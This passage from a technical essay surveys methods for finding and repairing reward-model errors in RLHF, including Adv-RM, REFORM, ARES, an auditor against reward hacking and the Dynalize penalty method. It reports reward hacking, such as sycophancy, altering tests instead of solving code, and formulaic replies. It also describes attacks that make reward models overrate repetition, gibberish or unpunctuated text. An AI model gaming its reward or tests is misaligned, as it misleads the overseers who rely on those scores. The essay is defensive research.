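If scores below −5 count as bad, the measured rate of bad answers falls about 8,000-fold, even though the true rate of harmful answers rises from 2 to 2.7 percent. RePULSe would make the blunt answer even rarer, but its target distribution would give the polite answer less weight, relative to its probability, than the refusal. To detect the increase, developers would need a check that doesn't rely on the reward model, such as human review or the word list in the two-token experiment.

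## Repairing reward models with examples of their own errors

Training on the lowest-scoring outputs can't remove a harmful output that the reward model scores well. To correct this error, developers need examples of it, which ordinary comparisons seldom contain. Several teams have therefore used a language model to find responses that a reward model scores wrongly, added them to its training data with the right label, and retrained it. Redwood did much the same by hand with its injury classifier.

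### Searching for disagreement between two reward models

An automatic search needs some way to tell that a high-scoring response is bad. Adv-RM, the method from Bukharin and colleagues, uses a second reward model for this. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores well and the second scores badly. If the target scores a response above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the response earns

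target's score − λ × second model's score,

with λ around 10. Every other response earns less than any that meets this condition.

Suppose λ = 10 and both reward models' scores average 0 on ordinary responses, with a standard deviation of 1. The search assigns a value of 31 to a response that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the second model. It assigns −13 to one that scores 2 and 1.5, so it moves away from responses that both models score highly. A response that both models score low fails the condition on the target's score. In a test where a larger reward model supplied the correct judgments, 93 percent of the attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 16 percent when the two scores had equal weight, and to zero without the condition.

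Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of the RewardBench benchmark at the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the new response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged about 50 pairs for each method, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Target | Poor responses it overrated | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
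|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repetitions of the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Two simpler attacks, one that swaps in synonyms and one that trains a policy on the target's score for too long, never exceeded 24 percent with human judges. The weaknesses were also fairly specific to each model, since responses that fooled one Nemotron model did not fool the other.

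Llama 405B confirmed only 24 percent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, while people confirmed 83 percent. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the examples may fool language model judges too. Nemotron and Llama 405B both belong to the Llama family, so they may share a weakness.

These tests don't show whether the targets would overrate a dangerous answer as readily as an unpunctuated one.

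### What disagreement reveals about quality

Disagreement between reward models predicted low quality in the responses that Adv-RM's search found, but not in ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data in different orders and compared their disagreement with the larger model's score, which they used as a proxy for true quality. The correlation was −0.70 for the responses Adv-RM found and −0.05 for ordinary ones.

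Simple algebra offers one explanation. Treat each score as true quality plus an error:

target's score = quality + target's error

second score = quality + second model's error

gap = target's error − second model's error.

Because quality cancels out of the gap, an excellent answer and a mediocre one can have the same gap. On ordinary responses, the gap mostly reflects training noise.

Because the search keeps the target's score high, a larger gap between the two models' scores now suggests a worse response. Suppose the search finds three responses that the target scores at 1.5, while the second model scores them at 1, −1 and −4. The gaps are 0.5, 2.5 and 5.5. If the second model is roughly right, the response with the largest gap is also the worst, because the target gives all three the same score and its error grows as quality falls.

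Bukharin and colleagues conclude that large disagreements can identify bad examples, but that penalizing all disagreement during policy training may only add noise. Some disagreement is normal. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten identically trained reward models scored the same responses differently, although it interprets the differences as meaningful. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an earlier study in which choosing training examples by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

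### Retraining on about 1,000 examples

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each bad response with an above-average ordinary response to the same prompt and label the ordinary one as better, without anyone having to read the pairs. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and search that model for new errors. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

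The main benefit was a delay in *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score while its responses stay the same or get worse. Bukharin and colleagues summarize the result as three times as many RLHF steps without reward hacking. In the experiment with human preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the experiment with simulated preferences, the repair only slightly improved the best policy.

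The repair barely changed the reward model's scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The overall score rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, and the safety score fell from 85.4 to 85.1 percent. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

### Steering text toward a single model's errors

A second reward model isn't always available, and its own errors limit the search. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe REFORM, which uses only the reward model under repair. It builds a response one token at a time:

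1. A language model trained to give good answers proposes its five likeliest next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the text so far with each of the five added.
3. The search picks a token that lowers the score, while also considering how likely the token is.

This tends to produce acceptable answers with unfairly low scores. To find blind spots, the search starts with a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers, and picks tokens that raise the reward model's score.

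Guided search can find text that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. If it chooses 20 tokens in a row that each have a probability of 5 percent, the sequence has a probability of about one in 10²⁶. But each token is still fairly plausible under the language model. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens at each step exposed more bad answers that the reward model overrated, but it made the text less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five.

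REFORM was tested on two sets of human preferences about safety, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data (about 42,500 pairs) and PKU BeaverTails (about 75,000). It searched for errors related to only 5 percent of the pairs and added two new pairs for each of those pairs, which enlarged the datasets by 10 percent. A competing method, which adds comparisons with random answers to other prompts, made them eight times as large.

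To measure robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang padded test responses with words, capitalized or repeated harmful terms, or misspelled them, then measured how much the reward model's accuracy fell. In a workshop version of the paper, which tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they reported an average improvement of 35 to 45 percent. Robustness to capitalization fell slightly. Several of the errors that the search found also involved capitals, misspellings or padding, so the test resembled the training data.

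After the repair, the Mistral model's accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on the Anthropic data and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on BeaverTails. Each set has 512 test pairs, so these are differences of three and nine pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang trained the repaired model from scratch. When they instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.5 percent, close to guessing.

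REFORM's choice of starting pairs may work against rare cases. It starts with the pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, meaning those it already gets right by the widest margin, because earlier research suggested that such pairs influence training most. These pairs can't include a kind of harm that is missing from the preference data. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim to find every error and say that generating all of them could be intractable.

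### Repairing the reward model and the policy together

Both methods look for errors in the reward model alone. In *ARES*, a framework for finding and repairing safety failures, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, also check whether the policy makes the same mistake. A language model called the Safety Mentor writes harmful requests in plausible contexts by combining entries from four lists, including one of harmful topics. It also writes a harmful response and a safe one to each request. The policy answers the request, a judge rates the answer from 0 (safe) to 5, and the reward model scores the responses. This reveals three types of failure:

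| What fails | What happens | What the example retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | The policy answers safely, but the reward model scores the mentor's harmful response well | Reward model |
| Policy only | The policy answers harmfully, and the reward model gives that answer a low score | Policy |
| Both at once | The policy answers harmfully, and the reward model gives that answer a high score | Both |

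Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first because they then use its scores to repair the policy. Training the policy first would reinforce any harmful answers that the reward model still scored too highly.

The experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, a 4-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter mentor, all with openly available weights. Liang did the work during an internship at Amazon, but it did not involve a production system. The table compares the policy after ordinary helpfulness training with two versions that received further safety training, one on 10,800 general safety comparisons and the other on 4,000 examples from ARES.

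| Measure | Helpfulness training | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, RedTeam | 28% | 67% | 96% |
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 80% | 77% | 82% |

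ARES had the highest safety scores on all four benchmarks. It refused slightly more harmless requests, and it scored lower on MMLU than training on general safety data did. Using a different mentor gave similar results.

Other experiments removed one part of the method at a time:

- **Adaptive search.** The mentor normally favors combinations that have worked before. Choosing them uniformly lowered the safety score from 95 to 88 percent on HarmBench and from 97 to 91 percent on StrongREJECT.
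- **Examples of harmless requests.** Without training data that discourages needless refusals, the refusal rate on XSTest rose from 10 to 19 percent.
- **General helpfulness data.** Without it, the MMLU score fell from 56 to 51 percent and the refusal rate rose to 14 percent.

In a separate comparison, Liang and colleagues repaired only the policy, using 3,000 requests and the original reward model. The repaired policy answered 86 percent of the HarmBench requests safely, compared with 91 percent when they repaired both models with 2,000 examples. This supports repairing the reward model but doesn't show which model to repair first, because neither version repaired the policy before the reward model.

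After repairing the system, Liang and colleagues ran the search again, and the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5 to 4.3 percent. The second search used the same method and lists, so it is a weak test of harms that the lists omit. The public benchmarks are better evidence of transfer, and the policy still gave unsafe answers to 3 to 5 percent of their requests. Liang and colleagues describe many of the failures from the second search as ambiguous and warn that trying to eliminate them all would make the policy refuse too much. They acknowledge that rare, long-context and multimodal cases may be underrepresented.

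The judge also limits what the search can find. Three security researchers reviewed 100 of its decisions and agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96 percent of its "unsafe" labels. Even if all 100 labels had been "safe" and correct, the judge could still miss harm in up to 3 percent of the answers it labels safe, by the rule of three.

### Errors that several models share

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can't find a bad response that both reward models score highly. Afrin and Shihab prove that analyzing the scores alone can't overcome this limitation, however many reward models there are. Suppose two models each give a response 8 points. Its true quality could be 8, or it could be 3 with both models overrating it by 5. More generally, adding any amount to a response's assumed quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged.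 Only outside evidence, such as a human judgment or a program that checks the answer, can distinguish between these possibilities.

Extra models add little when their errors are correlated. If J models have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the variance as much as averaging this many independent models would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, two models are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, nine to 1.8, and no number of models to more than two. In one experiment, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites Kohli's similar finding that nine leading language model judges provide only about two independent votes. It also proposes detecting some shared errors without labels by counting contradictions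 that several models have in common, but this misses consistent shared errors because they produce no contradictions.

Even these estimates describe typical errors. Two reward models could have nearly independent errors on ordinary answers and still both overrate one rare kind of dangerous advice, perhaps because neither training set contained it. This shared error would hardly change the correlation. Afrin and Shihab caution that their covariance measure gives no guarantee about rare, extreme errors.

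*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares Adv-RM with the paper's own method on three common kinds of reward hacking, and the results suggest that shared errors matter in practice. The paper's method trains a policy called the Hacker to exploit a reward model, and a classifier called the Auditor to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During RLHF, the Auditor reduces the reward for responses that look like exploits. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, where *sycophancy* means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming includes altering tests instead of solving the problem.

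| Training | Sycophancy | Average summary length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| RLHF after Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 tokens | 36.4% |
| RLHF after retraining on the Hacker's examples | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| RLHF with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

Adv-RM removed much of the increase in each behavior but left code gaming almost ten times as common as before RLHF. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining problems to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data.

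The Auditor's results suggest that a reward model may contain information that its final score leaves out. Among 1,000 high-scoring responses, the average score was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor's average estimate of the probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine ones and 0.21 for the exploits. But the Auditor didn't transfer well to unfamiliar exploits. In tests of transfer between code gaming and the other two behaviors, it ranked a genuine response above an exploit only 55 to 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The Auditor also stays fixed during RLHF, so longer training might produce responses that exploit it too.

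### Attacks outside the training examples

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training a reward model against one kind of attack protects it from others. They didn't test Adv-RM itself, but an assumption behind it is that learning from some errors prevents others. They note that Bukharin and colleagues had not checked their repaired models against standard attacks.

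They trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model and gave each attack up to 512 rounds of edits. Three attacks tried to make a rejected response outscore the chosen one. The fourth inserted an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeded if the score went up.

| Trained against | Typos and word swaps | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word replacements | Unrelated sentences |
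|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and word swaps | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against token swaps lowered their success rate by 27 percentage points but hardly changed the success rate of plausible word replacements. No version of the model was trained against word replacements, and they still succeeded against the combined model 97 percent of the time. Tamber and colleagues deliberately chose a very large editing budget and consider the number of edits more informative than the success rate. By that measure, the combined training helped, because the average number of editing rounds for word replacements rose from 49 to 83.

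The combined training also improved the results of RLHF. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a language model judge preferred the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with this reward model in 46.3 percent of comparisons and the policy trained with an ordinary reward model in 42.6 percent; the rest were ties. So a reward model can become more useful on average even though almost every determined attack of one kind still works against it.

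In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite years of attempts to fix them. They also found new biases toward particular models' styles and answer orders.

Researchers can correct a bias more directly once they can describe it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses, identified six features that a reward model might reward for the wrong reasons, and generated training data to counter them. After training on this data, three reward models did better on two tests of bias. But a kind of response that makes up one in 10,000 would have only about a 1 percent chance of appearing among those 100 responses.

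### A clinical reward model, repaired and hacked again

The closest evidence to production training comes from Sword Health, a healthcare company. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write replies in mental health conversations, using the company's own reward model, which was trained on clinical psychologists' judgments. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark of counseling quality fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60 percent.

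Baldo and colleagues then collected responses containing the behaviors that the policy had exploited and paired them with high-scoring responses that lacked those behaviors. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set (78.6 versus 78.5 percent). When they trained a policy with it, the policy mostly found different behaviors to exploit, and benchmark quality again rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing.

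The result from Baldo and colleagues shows that a repair can include 15 times as many examples as one round of Adv-RM, all from real policy training, and still leave other weaknesses for the next policy to exploit. This is consistent with the result from Bukharin and colleagues, who delayed reward hacking without claiming to prevent it forever. Their search also had a second round, while Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model once.

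Baldo and colleagues instead correct the reward while the policy trains. In their method, Dynalize, a language model reads 32 recent responses every five steps and looks for suspicious patterns that the reward model seems to reward. A second language model then checks every new response for these patterns and subtracts 0.5 points from the reward for each one it finds. When these penalties were applied to the original reward model's rewards, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 near the end of training, compared with 3.39 without the penalties.

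Dynalize works best on behaviors that have already become common. Each check covers 32 responses, two for each of 16 prompts, and a pattern counts only if it appears for at least two prompts. A behavior in 1 percent of responses would meet this requirement in about 4 percent of checks, and a one-in-a-million behavior in about one check out of two billion. The checks would almost certainly never find the rarer behavior unless the reward model overrated it and training made it common.
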